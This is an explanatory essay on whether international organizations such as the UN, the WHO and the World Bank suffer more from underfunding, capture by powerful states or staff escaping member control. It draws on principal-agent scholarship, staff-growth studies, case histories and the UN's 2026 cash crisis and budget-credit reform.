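# Whether international organizations suffer more from weakness than from runaway autonomy

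## What weakness, state capture and runaway autonomy mean

An international organization is a body that states set up by agreement, with governing organs in which those states vote and usually a permanent staff. Examples include the United Nations, the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) describes two contradictory complaints that critics tend to make about these organizations. One is that they have escaped control, like Frankenstein's monster. Protesters at the 1999 WTO meeting in Seattle said this about economists who had made their careers inside the global institutions, and critics of the European Union say it about officials in Brussels. The other complaint is that the organizations are too obedient, and that powerful Western states use them to impose their will while multilateral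 procedure disguises it.

The same chapter also records the complaint that the trouble in Bosnia and Rwanda was that states would not give peacekeepers the authority and the means to act.

Each complaint calls for a different remedy. If staff act too independently, member states should tighten their control. If staff lack money and powers, members should pay more and interfere less. If one powerful member dominates the organization, the others need protection from that member, and giving "the members" more control could make things worse. So it matters which complaint is right more often, and judging that requires knowing how states set up an organization.

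### How states build an organization

International organizations are normally founded by treaty. *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy* (Giesen, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes this treaty as an incomplete contract, in which the founders settle the organization's membership, purpose, basic principles and some first commitments but leave later decisions to its own bodies. The founders have little choice, since the drafters of a health treaty, for example, cannot list the epidemics of the next fifty years.

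International organizations have much the same bodies everywhere. An assembly or council of all members meets at intervals and makes the major decisions. A smaller executive board often supervises the work between meetings. A secretariat of permanent staff prepares and carries out decisions under an executive head, whose title may be secretary-general, director-general or president. *Institutional pioneers in world politics*, a study of regional organizations, found a secretariat, a standing body of ministers or similar representatives, and an executive organ in all or almost all of the organizations it sampled. Most also had some way of settling disputes.

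Voting rules differ much more. Many assemblies give each state one vote, the World Bank weights votes by shareholding, and five states hold a veto in the UN Security Council. These rules also affect how easily members can correct their staff. If a correction requires unanimous consent, a single member that likes what the staff are doing can block it.

States can give an international organization power by delegating or by pooling. They delegate when they hand a task to staff or judges. They pool when they decide together, in a body of their own representatives, and accept that the result binds each of them. According to *Discovering cooperation*, delegated tasks range from supplying expert information and sorting proposals to making binding decisions and punishing states that break the rules. If states pool a lot and delegate little, the organization can have real authority over them but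 hardly any staff who could escape their control.

Suppose American voters want the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, to stop financing dams that ruin rivers. They cannot instruct the Bank directly, but they elect a Congress that controls the money the United States pays in and can pass a law telling the American representative on the Bank's board how to vote. The Treasury, which manages American participation, turns that law into instructions for the representative. Directors representing the other member states have their own instructions. If enough of them agree, the board adopts a policy and the Bank's president tells the staff to apply it. A team of engineers and economists then has to decide what counts as ruining a river when it assesses a particular dam, in a country whose finance minister badly wants the loan.

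Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, a study of environmental reform at the World Bank, identify long chains of this sort as a persistent problem in the study of international organizations. Part of what voters want can be lost at every link. A voter who dislikes the dam that gets built will probably blame the Bank's staff, though the board may have weakened the policy or the Treasury may never have pressed for it.

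### Where the money comes from

The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024), which collects financial figures from the UN's bodies, sorts their income into four types.

Assessed contributions are dues that members must pay by a fixed scale. For the UN's regular budget, the scale mainly follows each country's share of world income. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Financing the UN Development System* (2025) reports that the scale also gives relief for debt and low income per head, has a floor and a ceiling, and is reviewed every three years. Shares range from 0.001 percent to 22 percent, according to Tamonan's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (2026). The United States is at the ceiling and also owes about 26 percent of the separate peacekeeping budget, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, while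 China's share of the regular budget is 20 percent. The obligation to pay is more legal than practical, because the UN can do very little to a state that does not pay beyond suspending its vote, according to Global Policy Forum's *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026*.

Voluntary core contributions are gifts that staff can spend wherever the need is greatest, but the donor can cut or stop them at any time. Earmarked contributions are gifts for a purpose the donor picks, such as a particular country, project or disease. The remaining type is money an organization earns from selling services or from investments.

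The UN system received $68.3 billion in 2024, according to Tamonan. Donors had earmarked $41.4 billion of it, while dues provided $13.8 billion and unearmarked voluntary contributions only $5.3 billion. According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation, the earmarked share rose from 51 percent in 2010 to 61 percent in 2023, while the combined share of dues and unearmarked voluntary contributions fell from 44 percent to 29 percent.

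The bodies in these averages are funded very differently. Dues supplied 93 percent of the income of the UN's peacekeeping department in 2023. At the WHO, dues supplied about 15 percent and earmarked gifts about 77 percent. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, collects no dues, and donors had earmarked nearly nine-tenths of what it received. UNOPS, which runs projects and buys supplies for others, is funded entirely by the fees it charges.

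How an international organization is funded affects who controls it. All members have some say, through the governing body, in how dues are spent, but a single donor decides what an earmarked gift is for. An organization's income can therefore grow while the part its members jointly control shrinks. Staff have some power to resist this. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) argues that the UN Secretary-General can refuse gifts whose conditions prevent the organization from carrying out agreed mandates. But only the member states can get each other to pay on time or shift the balance back from gifts to dues.

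### Principals, agents and the room between them

Most of the scholarship on whether organizations escape their members borrows its vocabulary from economics. A principal is a party that both grants authority and can take it back, and an agent is the party that acts on that authority. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the US Congress becomes a president's principal when it lets him write environmental regulations on its behalf and keeps the power to revoke that permission. Its power to impeach and remove him does not by itself make it his principal.

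Here the member states are the principal and the organization is the agent, but the fit is imperfect in two respects. First, the principal is a group. Tierney (2008) notes that when President George W. Bush wanted a Security Council resolution authorizing force against Iraq, the United States had to persuade the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. The principal's wishes are whatever the members pass under the voting rule, and a single member is only part of the principal, however large it is or strongly it objects. Second, the members also sit inside the agent. *Multilateral Development Banks as Agents of Connectivity* calls it a paradox that states create the organization from outside and then take seats in its assembly, lend it their nationals and influence who manages it.

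Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion from autonomy. Discretion is the leeway a principal deliberately gives an agent in deciding how to do a job. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill, for example, grants more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault at noon. Autonomy is the range of independent action the agent still has once the principal's controls are in place, because the principal's ways of selecting, monitoring and punishing agents are imperfect.

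The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq are an example of how far discretion and autonomy can diverge. The inspectors had substantial discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them to produce particular results. Someone who had read only the inspectors' terms of reference would have overestimated their independence. Scholars therefore distinguish de jure autonomy, which the written rules grant, from de facto autonomy, which the staff have in practice.

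Autonomy is an agent's room to act independently, and agency slack is use of that room in ways the principal does not want. Slack can be shirking, when the agent does too little, or slippage, when the agent moves policy toward its own preferences. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. President Trump threatened to leave the WHO because, he said, it had failed to fulfil its mandate in the coronavirus pandemic, which is a charge of shirking. Several American administrations made a charge of slippage when they blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, its court of appeal for trade disputes, saying that the judges were inventing rules. Both examples are accusations by one member, and such accusations are much easier to find than proof of slack.

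Some loss is normal in any delegation, since even a perfectly loyal agent takes money and effort to hire and supervise. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that international delegation is not inherently harder to design well than domestic delegation, but they never suggest that it avoids these losses. "Runaway" autonomy therefore has to mean much more than ordinary losses.

Scholars disagree about what autonomy is. Giesen and colleagues say an organization has it whenever the organization's own features, and not just the sum of what members want, shape its decisions. By that standard, even a committee of national officials can generate autonomy without a secretariat. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, set a far stricter test. Staff must act on their own and against the intentions of the members as a whole, and the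 members must be unable to overturn what the staff did. Scholars studying the same organizations will therefore find autonomy nearly everywhere under the first definition and seldom under the second. The principal-agent definition, room for independent action, best suits a comparison of failures because it leaves open whether anyone objected to how the agent used that room.

### Three failures

Weakness is having too little money, staff or authority to carry out the mandate, so members can cause it by adding work, even if they cut nothing. The Center on International Cooperation sees this happening at the UN, where mandates keep expanding while money with conditions is replacing collective funding.

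From outside, weakness is easy to mistake for shirking because both leave work undone. In 1993 the UN's inspection unit reported that the WHO was falling short in improving local health systems, and members froze its regular budget. Heldt and colleagues treat the freeze as consistent with members punishing slack. But the freeze alone doesn't show whether staff had been idle or had lacked the means to do the work, and if they had lacked the means, it made the problem worse.

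State capture is the use of an organization by one or a few states for national ends, at the expense of its stated purpose. A large shareholder that wins a vote because the treaty gives it more votes has influence, which becomes capture only when it undermines that purpose. Captured staff may also be disobeying the members as a group, which makes capture look like slippage. The difference is whether policy has moved toward the staff's preferences, which indicates slippage, or toward some member's, which indicates capture.

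Runaway autonomy is large and lasting slippage that member states cannot correct without unacceptable sacrifices. Cortell and Peterson's test comes close to this but sets no threshold for size. Their cases show why size matters. During the SARS epidemic, WHO doctors began issuing travel warnings, which the organization had not done before. WTO judges gave non-state groups a standing in trade disputes that they had previously lacked. In both cases staff shifted policy toward their own preferences, but they had the open or tacit support of some member states, and we would need a further argument to call either shift large enough to be runaway. If staff persuade the members to approve a change, it is not runaway autonomy, even if the idea came from the staff.

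Real cases rarely fit just one of these categories. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine as a member. The American government saw this as slippage by the secretariat, and Heldt and colleagues list it as such. But Russia and the African and Arab states had backed the admission, so it is hard to describe as staff defying the member states. The United States stopped paying its dues in response to what it saw as too much independence, and UNESCO's budget fell substantially.

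All three failures can coexist in one organization. Suppose twelve coastal states found an agency to police overfishing. Their dues pay for ten inspectors, but the job needs sixty. The largest fishing nation donates the agency's only patrol aircraft, on condition that it never flies over that nation's own fleet. The agency's director interprets a vague clause broadly and starts publishing a blacklist of ports. Nine members want the list withdrawn, but withdrawal requires unanimity and three members like it. The agency is weak, captured and runaway at once, so there is no point in classifying it under only one failure. Researchers can instead compare how often each failure occurs across many organizations and how much harm it does.

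### What "suffer more" could mean

Failures of international organizations can be compared by at least three measures: how often they occur, how much they damage the organization's mandate, and how hard they are to reverse. The ranking can depend on which measure is used. For example, late dues might be the most common failure, but the damage might be modest and end once members pay, while the lasting harm might come from a rare case in which a secretariat escapes its member states' control.

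Comparing how often weakness and runaway autonomy occur requires choosing what to count. An organization can be short of money for thirty years and overstep its mandate in one afternoon, so counting years and counting decisions will give different results. The same evidence can also be classified in different ways. Heldt and colleagues infer slack partly from budget and staff cuts, on the theory that members cut what displeases them, though they acknowledge that cuts happen for other reasons. Someone else could count those cuts as evidence of weakness.

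Runaway autonomy is hard to reverse by definition, because an episode that members could easily correct does not count as runaway. This difficulty is therefore not evidence that runaway autonomy is worse than weakness or state capture. A fair comparison depends on how hard those two are to reverse in practice. Members can restore a budget, but that may not bring back experienced staff who have left, and a state that profits from capture can often vote against the reform that would end it.

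A joint AI project is a proposed organization in which several governments would together build and control frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Its designers face this question because they must decide its funding, voting rules and staff powers before it has a track record, and because most of the controls that would stop its staff from acting independently of members' wishes would also let members deprive it of resources or use it for their own ends.

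## The view that international organizations escape their members

Roland Vaubel, an economist at the University of Mannheim, has argued since the 1980s that governments cannot properly control the international organizations they create. His argument comes from public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. *Staff growth in international organizations* (Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu, 2007) briefly sets out the argument and tests it on half a century of staff numbers.

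Vaubel and his co-authors expect democratic control of international officials to be especially poor because the chain of delegation from voters is so long. The officials have their own reasons to want a bigger organization, which brings them power, prestige and amenities. At the organizations for which Vaubel and his co-authors cite figures, officials also earn at least 50 percent more after tax than comparable national officials.

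Members could still control the staff by monitoring them closely, but monitoring is expensive, and the member that does it gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose an organization wastes $20 million of a $1 billion budget. A member that pays 1 percent of the budget would save $200,000 a year if the waste stopped. If it spends $500,000 finding the waste and persuading the other members to act, it loses $300,000 in the first year, even though the members together save forty times what it spent. A member paying 22 percent would save $4.4 million and has good reason to investigate, while one paying 0.001 percent, the lowest share on the UN scale, would save $200.

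The problem gets worse as an organization adds members. Each new member reduces the others' shares, so they gain less from monitoring. It is also one more government to persuade before anything can change. Information becomes harder to get too, because a larger membership usually means a larger organization, longer distances and more languages.

The free-rider argument gives a better reason to expect overstaffed organizations than to expect organizations that defy their members on things the members care about. A member's share of any saving equals its share of the budget, so a small contributor gains little from cutting waste. But a country that pays 0.01 percent of the World Bank's costs may care a great deal about a dam the Bank is financing upriver, and it will watch that project whatever its share.

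### Fifty years of staff numbers

Vaubel and colleagues tested the argument using staff numbers because these are easier to measure than other signs of inefficiency. They collected figures from 27 organizations for 1950 to 2001 but left three out of the statistical analysis because their membership had not grown or had grown only recently. In the remaining 24, staff grew by an average of 3.2 percent a year while membership grew by 2.5 percent. Civilian government employment in 18 rich countries grew by 2.1 percent a year over a similar period.

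The main test uses 817 observations, each covering one organization in one year. It estimates that a 1 percent rise in the number of members accompanies a 1.36 percent rise in staff, after allowing for differences between organizations and for changes in their tasks. This implies that an organization that doubles its membership ends up with about 2.6 times the staff.

The authors acknowledge that an elasticity above 1 does not prove that staff are exploiting weak control. Coordination also becomes harder as an organization grows. Fifty officials can form 1,225 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so an organization that doubles in size may need extra people just to keep everyone informed.

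A more serious problem is that staff and membership both rose for most of the period, and quantities that rise together for fifty years will look related whether or not one causes the other. Several statistical corrections are available, and each lowers the estimate. Adding a time trend reduces the elasticity to 1.02. Adjusting for each year gives 0.92, and accounting for staff numbers in the previous three years gives a long-run figure of 0.82. Combining the last two corrections gives 0.39. Vaubel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results depend on leaving such corrections out. Staff did grow faster than membership, but after the corrections there is no good evidence that a rise in membership causes a more than proportional rise in staff.

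They also looked at the largest contributor, which had the most to gain from monitoring. Their theory implies that staff should be smaller where that contributor pays a larger share, but when they added the share to the analysis, a larger share went with a larger staff. They suggest this is because the United States started monitoring more strictly under President Reagan, while its share was falling. So they combined the American share with the president's party, and found that a larger share did go with a smaller staff under Republican presidents. That result holds when they account for a time trend, but not when they apply the full set of corrections. I would also give it less weight because they tried this version of the hypothesis only after the simpler one had failed.

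The history of the 1980s is more informative than the regressions. Average staff growth fell from 4.6 percent a year before 1985 to 1.2 percent afterwards, in most cases because of American pressure. Staff shrank by 3.7 percent a year at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and by 2.1 percent at UNESCO. The study concludes that there is no "iron law" of bureaucratic growth. At least one very large member could curb the growth once it cared enough, so the growth does not meet the definition of runaway autonomy. A defender of Vaubel's view can reply that only the largest contributor, under an unusually hostile government, managed this. Even then, total staff in the 24 organizations rose by 21 percent between 1985 and about 2000.

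### Did members simply ask for more?

Secretariats may also have grown because their members gave them more to do. Trade, travel and pollution across borders all increased after 1950, and governments wanted help with them.

Vaubel and colleagues tried to allow for this. For the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Bank's private-sector arm, they counted agreements, projects or programs. For the European Union, they counted legal acts and similar documents. For the other organizations, they looked for runs of years in which staff numbers departed from what membership and past staffing would predict, and adjusted for those that an important change in tasks could explain. This method will catch a sudden new mandate, but it can easily miss duties that build up slowly over thirty years, and it would then count the staff hired for them as unexplained growth.

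They also found, to their surprise, that organizations with a higher proportion of industrial countries among their members had more staff. They attribute this to those countries' greater willingness to pay. This fits the rival reading, because if members are willingly paying for more staff, the growth is hardly an escape from their control.

The best evidence for Vaubel's view compares staff with workload. In earlier work he found that the size of the IMF's staff did not depend on the payments problems of members short of reserves, which are the members most likely to need its loans. He also found that the World Bank's staff numbers did not follow the number of new credits it issued. These findings cover only two organizations, and a count of credits is a poor guide to how difficult each one is to prepare. But they address the right question, which is whether an organization has more people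 than its work requires.

### Power that comes from expertise

The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore also think that international organizations act independently of states, but they doubt that a desire for bigger budgets explains it. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), they pointed out that many of NATO's officials had opposed its expansion. They argue that officials care about money and territory, but that professional norms often matter as much or more.

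Following the sociologist Max Weber, they trace the power of officials to two sources. One is rational-legal authority, which officials hold because their office requires them to apply general rules. People tend to accept an official's decision because it appears impersonal, even when they dislike the result. The other source is expertise, since a government that needs specialists to tell it what is happening will find it hard to overrule them.

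UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, is an example of this. Its definitions strongly influence who counts as a refugee and who counts as a migrant looking for work, as well as how staff treat these people. Barnett and Finnemore describe a view among UNHCR officials that refugees are powerless by definition, so nobody needs to consult them about being sent home. At the World Bank, the staff's idea of "development" has shaped what poor countries' governments do far more than the Bank's share of aid money would suggest.

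If this is right, closer monitoring will help less than Vaubel expects. Member states checking whether UNHCR is doing its job will look at refugee figures, and UNHCR's own categories determine whom those figures include. An official can also follow every rule and still do harm, because the rules have become more important than their purpose. Barnett and Finnemore call such cases pathologies, and observe that organizations often repeat self-defeating behavior without their members punishing them for it.

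Their evidence comes from detailed studies of individual organizations, and they do not claim to have found a general rule for when staff will get their way. Many of their examples also show power over the people or governments subject to an organization's decisions. The World Bank can dictate terms to a poor borrower while doing exactly what its largest shareholders want. Showing that an organization has escaped its members would require evidence that the members as a group wanted something else and could not get it.

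### Staff who design the next organization

Officials may have the most influence before an organization exists. Governments setting up a new one often ask the staff of existing organizations for help. In *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2014) argue that governments can give these staff more discretion when the two sides disagree, although principals are usually expected to give less discretion to agents who disagree with them.

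In their model, a group of states faces a new problem that existing organizations handle badly. The states can leave things as they are, design a new organization themselves and risk getting it wrong, or delegate the design to officials who know how such organizations work. But good design takes effort, and the officials may lose money and responsibilities to the new organization. If the officials don't try, the states end up with an organization no better than one they could have designed alone. Discretion gives the officials a reason to do the work, because it lets them shape the new organization to suit themselves.

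A simplified example with invented numbers shows why disagreement can increase discretion. The possible designs lie on a line, with the present situation at 0 and the states' favorite design at 10. Officials gain one point for every step the result moves toward their own favorite and lose one for every step past it. They also lose 3 points for the effort of producing a new design, and nothing changes unless they make that effort.

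- Officials whose favorite is 8 will work even if the states insist on 10. They gain 8 points on the way to their favorite, lose 2 by going past it, and the remaining 6 more than cover the effort.
- Officials whose favorite is 6 would be left with only 2 points at 10, so they refuse. The states have to let them bring the design back to 9.
- Officials whose favorite is 4 will not work for anything beyond 5.
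- Officials whose favorite is 2 can never gain enough to cover the effort, and no delegation takes place.

The closer the officials' preferences are to the status quo, the more the states have to concede, until no deal is possible. This holds only when the work is burdensome and the officials want less change than the states do. Officials who prefer 14 would willingly work toward 10, so the states can control them tightly.

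Johnson and Urpelainen's main case is UNAIDS, the UN's joint program on AIDS. By the early 1990s the WHO, the World Bank and four other UN bodies each had an AIDS program. The WHO's, the leading one, had raised $37 million in a single year, and by 1990 it had agreements to set up programs in 155 of the WHO's 166 member states. In 1993 donors including the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands demanded a single organization to replace the separate programs, but officials at all six bodies objected.

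The donors threatened to cut off funding for the six programs. Johnson and Urpelainen argue that the threat was not credible, because any new body would need the agencies' medical knowledge and local contacts. So the donors let a committee of the six agencies design the new body, UNAIDS. The officials first wanted to choose its board themselves and give it control over spending and hiring. The final design was milder but still unusual. States rotate through 22 seats on the board, while the founding agencies have permanent places. Five more seats go to representatives of civil society, which no UN governing board had provided for before.

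A Dutch official complained that the agencies' employees had been "too powerful". Even so, the donors got the single program they had asked for, over the objections of all six agencies. Member states also kept the formal decision, since the UN's Economic and Social Council established the program by resolution in 1994, according to Nancy Johnson's *UNAIDS (Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS)* (2005). The civil society members of the board are not full voting members, according to Busby's *Are states losing control to IOs?* (2015), a review of later work by Tana Johnson. The officials greatly influenced the board's design but had much less influence over whether the board would exist.

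When officials wanted to go further than the member states wanted, the states controlled them more easily. In the early 1980s the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was drawing up an ambitious plan to reduce pollution in the Caribbean. The United States paid about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget, and the Reagan administration proposed to stop paying altogether but settled for a reduction. UNEP's staff stayed in the negotiations, but the governments vetted their suggestions thoroughly, and the 1983 convention left out the specific targets the staff had wanted.

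Johnson and Urpelainen took a random sample of 180 international organizations and found that officials from existing organizations had taken part in designing about 65 percent of them. In roughly 80 cases, however, they recorded the officials as providing only support services for negotiations among states. They found evidence of a larger role in only about 35 cases, though the true number may be higher because they put unclear cases in the lower category. Officials were more often involved where the new organization needed technical knowledge. States acting alone created 64 percent of the organizations that needed little expertise and 23 percent of those that needed the most.

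### Are these organizations harder to control?

Tana Johnson took the argument further in her 2014 book *Organizational Progeny*. In its opening chapter, "The Making of Global Governance", she argues that officials who help to design a new organization protect it from states. She calls this protection insulation and assesses it by how far states dominate the funding, how often they hold oversight meetings, whether they have a veto, and whether government delegates have all the seats. Overall, she finds that insulation increases with the officials' role in setting the agenda for the design. Busby reports that an organization that officials designed with little or no input from states was 46 percentage points less likely to face an oversight meeting at least once a year.

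Johnson's leading example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Officials of the UN Environment Programme began pressing for an international climate body in 1985, against the wishes of the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states. Together with officials of the World Meteorological Organization, they then set up their own provocative advisory group without the states. After that, governments could no longer keep the subject off the international agenda. The Reagan administration proposed the IPCC, in Johnson's account because it now looked better than the alternative.

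In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush refused to renominate the American scientist who chaired the IPCC, and sent diplomats abroad to campaign for an Indian economist instead. The economist won, and promptly criticized American environmental policy. Johnson argues that this shows how little control the United States had over an organization it had supposedly created. But the United States did succeed in replacing the chair, and government delegates go through the summaries of the IPCC's reports line by line before publication.

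Busby admires the book's research but does not accept the claim in its subtitle that states are "losing control". States can withhold money from an organization, turn to other organizations, or change its leadership and rules. He points out that the secretariat of the UN climate convention has very little freedom, since it organizes the negotiations but states make the decisions. At the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, audits in 2011 found that recipients had diverted modest sums. Under American pressure, the board forced the executive director to accept a general manager. The director resigned, and the former head of the American government's AIDS program took over.

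Johnson acknowledges limits to the theory. States closely guard matters of security and survival, and a small, capable group of states that agrees on its goals can design an organization without outside help. When the United States and other wealthy democracies created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering, international officials had almost no part in the design, and the states kept very strict formal control. About 13 percent of the organizations in her sample deal with security or similarly sensitive matters, so she thinks the theory applies to most of the rest.

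Her statistics measure how many formal controls states have. An organization that meets its members every second year has more de jure autonomy than one that meets them every six months, but its staff may do nothing that the members would object to. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some organizations begin with weaker controls, but the 46-point figure does not show whether their staff then take advantage of them.

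### Powers taken in a crisis

Emergencies can give an organization new powers much faster than skillful design or slow growth can. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, compares this to the emergency powers of national governments. In a crisis, an international organization stretches its authority and infringes the rights of those subject to its rules. Kreuder-Sonnen calls this an "authority leap", to distinguish it from mission creep, and finds examples at the UN Security Council, the WHO and the European Union. Some of these are poor examples of staff escaping state control. The Security Council is made up of fifteen governments, so when it takes new powers, UN members without a seat on the Council lose control to other states, not to staff.

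What happens after the crisis matters most for the escape view. The new powers may become permanent, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet, or members may take them back, which is a rollback, and the WHO has experienced both.

During the SARS epidemic of 2003, WHO staff issued travel warnings without waiting for a new mandate, and the organization kept these powers afterwards. In 2005 its members adopted revised International Health Regulations, under which the WHO can declare an international health emergency and recommend what states should do. It cannot compel them, but Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder (2014) argue in *The WHO's new emergency powers* that governments treat its declarations as authoritative in practice. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014) note in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* that other scholars have read the revised regulations as a transfer of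 authority from states to the organization.

Benvenisti (2020), a legal scholar, interprets the same reform in nearly the opposite way, arguing that in 2005 the members declined a chance to give the WHO the tools it needed to manage pandemics. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the WHO kept the ability to warn and recommend but never got the ability to enforce. The members also negotiated and adopted the new rules themselves, so staff acted first and members approved later. The members can change the rules again, and in June 2024 they adopted what Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the most significant reform of the regulations since 2005.

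The rollback followed the swine flu pandemic of 2009. The WHO's declaration of a pandemic and its emergency measures provoked a backlash that led to several restrictions on its authority, as Kreuder-Sonnen recounts in E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference between the two outcomes to rhetorical power. New powers last if their supporters can persuade others that the measures were proportionate to the threat, and members withdraw them if the critics win that argument. This is plausible, but it would be hard to tell in advance which side has more rhetorical power, and tempting afterwards to attribute more of it to whichever side won.

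### What the view predicts

Disputes between a secretariat and its largest contributor are a useful test of whether international organizations escape their members. If they do, policy should move toward what the staff want, even when the most powerful members object. Someone who thinks powerful states run these organizations would expect policy to move toward those states instead. The American campaign over the IPCC's chair partly fits the view that organizations escape their members, but the pressure on UNEP and the change of leadership at the Global Fund fit it badly.

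The views also differ on what more money would do. If the main problem is a lack of money, extra funds without conditions should improve the organizations' work. Vaubel's argument implies that much of the money would go to posts and activities the members did not ask for. By contrast, the political scientist Ranjit Lall argues that autonomy improves results.

Only the escape view implies that it matters who drafted an organization's founding rules. It predicts that organizations designed by international officials will have weaker controls than similar ones designed by states, and Johnson's data support this. It also predicts that members who later agree that the staff have gone too far will find it slow and difficult to correct them. Studies of slack across UN bodies and the long dispute over the WTO's Appellate Body are better places to look for evidence of this difficulty than staff numbers.

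The free-rider argument predicts that staff will have the most freedom in an organization with many small contributors, because none of them gains much by monitoring it. Such an organization is also the hardest for any one state to control through funding. Members who spread the cost widely to prevent that control may therefore leave no member with a good reason to check the accounts.

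## The view that they are too poor and too weak to do their work

The United States and China together owe 42 percent of the UN's regular budget. If both pay late, the UN will have only 58 percent of its budget until they pay, even if the other 191 members pay in full and on time. Those who think international organizations are mainly too weak see such shortfalls as normal. Governments approve ambitious mandates, and their finance ministries or legislatures decide later, and separately, whether to send the money.

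Vaubel's free-rider argument supports this view as well as his own. A state that stops paying its dues keeps all of the money and loses only its share of the benefit from the work that goes undone, so every member should be tempted to stop. Many members still pay promptly, but one or two large ones can leave an organization short of money by not paying. By the end of April 2026, 106 of the UN's 193 members had paid that year's dues in full, the most at that time of year in two decades, according to the UN briefing *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). At the same briefing, the UN's top management official warned that cash would run out in mid-August.

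### How a late payment shrinks the next budget

Once the General Assembly approves a budget, the Secretariat calculates each member's share and sends bills due within 30 days. In 2026 only 55 members met that deadline. A government can stay eighteen months behind indefinitely without losing its vote in the General Assembly. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* explains that a member loses its vote only when it owes more than two years' dues, and that even then it may get a grace period.

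A hypothetical organization has a budget of $1,000 million, or about $83 million a month, and no reserves. Its largest member owes 22 percent of that and pays nothing. The others pay their $780 million early in the year. If the staff spend at the approved rate, the money runs out in the second week of October. The finance office foresees this in January, so it freezes hiring, postpones projects and holds the year's spending to $780 million. On December 31 the books list the $220 million it never received as "unspent".

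Until the summer of 2026, the UN's rules treated such a sum as leftover money. The organization had to credit it to all members, in proportion to their shares, as a discount on later bills. In the example, the members that paid get $172 million off their next bill, and the member that did not pay gets $48 million off. The next budget is again $1,000 million, but the paying members owe only $608 million of it. If the largest member still pays nothing, the organization has only that $608 million to spend and reports $392 million as unspent, so the next discount is even bigger.

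| Year | Cash received under the old rule ($ million) | "Unspent" at year's end ($ million) | Cash received if nothing is credited back ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 220 | 780 |
| 2 | 608 | 392 | 780 |
| 3 | 475 | 525 | 780 |

Income falls by 22 percent a year in this example, though no member has voted for a smaller organization. The real decline is slower, because the UN has some reserves, the credits reach members about a year after the books close, and the largest member usually pays something eventually. But the reserves are small. Because members still owed $859 million in dues at the end of 2023, the UN started 2024 with $67 million in cash, about a week's spending, and then had to return $114 million in credits. Louis (2026), in *UN risks going broke by August end*, reports that the United States received a 2024 credit of about $65 million for money it had not contributed.

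Late payments cause a milder version of the problem. The UN cannot do much with dues that arrive in November or December, because its budget year is about to end and it has already postponed the work.

The rule was 75 years old, and it makes some sense as a control on staff, because a secretariat that must return unspent money cannot quietly build up its own fund. But this safeguard against too much independence also made the organization poorer, and it did so fastest when members were already failing to pay.

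### The cash crisis of 2026

The UN's collections in 2025 were the lowest in seven years, and unpaid dues reached a record $1.57 billion. To meet the September payroll, the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from its working capital fund. It then borrowed $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), but still nearly ran out of cash in December.

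Members responded by shrinking the budget. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed cutting $577 million and 2,681 posts, the UN reported. The General Assembly settled on $3.45 billion for 2026, about $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The UN cut some 2,900 posts on January 1, though the American mission to the UN counts nearly 2,600. Guterres told members in October that the Secretariat had lost 3,116, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

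Cutting the budget reduces what each member owes but does not make members pay. In late January Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" and told members that cash for the regular budget could run out by July. The United States then owed that budget $2.196 billion and paid about $160 million of it in February, according to AP. At the end of April it still owed $2.04 billion, and China owed $429 million. For peacekeeping, the United States owed another $2.25 billion and China another $870 million. Guterres had already asked the peacekeeping missions to cut spending by 15 percent and to send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel.

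The crediting rule was about to make things much worse. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, said the organization would have had to give up about $225 million in July 2026, $420 million in January 2027 and $900 million the following July, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The total was roughly $1.5 billion, much of which the UN had never received.

On June 30 the members changed the rule for a four-year trial. The UN reported that Ramanathan expected the change to reduce the returns over the next twelve months to about $320 million. Under the decision, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN returns money that it received and did not spend, but not money that never arrived. It also returns some smaller items, such as cancelled commitments from earlier years. If a member is in arrears, its credit goes toward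 its debt. In the worked example, the organization received and spent $780 million, so it would return nothing, and its income would stay at the level in the table's last column.

The new method leaves some of the old problems in place. The UN must still return dues that arrive too late in December to be used, because it has received the cash, and the work it postponed stays undone. If payments in one year, including payments of old debts, exceed that year's total dues, the UN must return the excess as well, so it still cannot save for the next bad year.

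The day after the vote, Ramanathan warned, "We don't have cash beyond August." He told reporters that he would keep the September meeting of world leaders going by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", as Louis reports.

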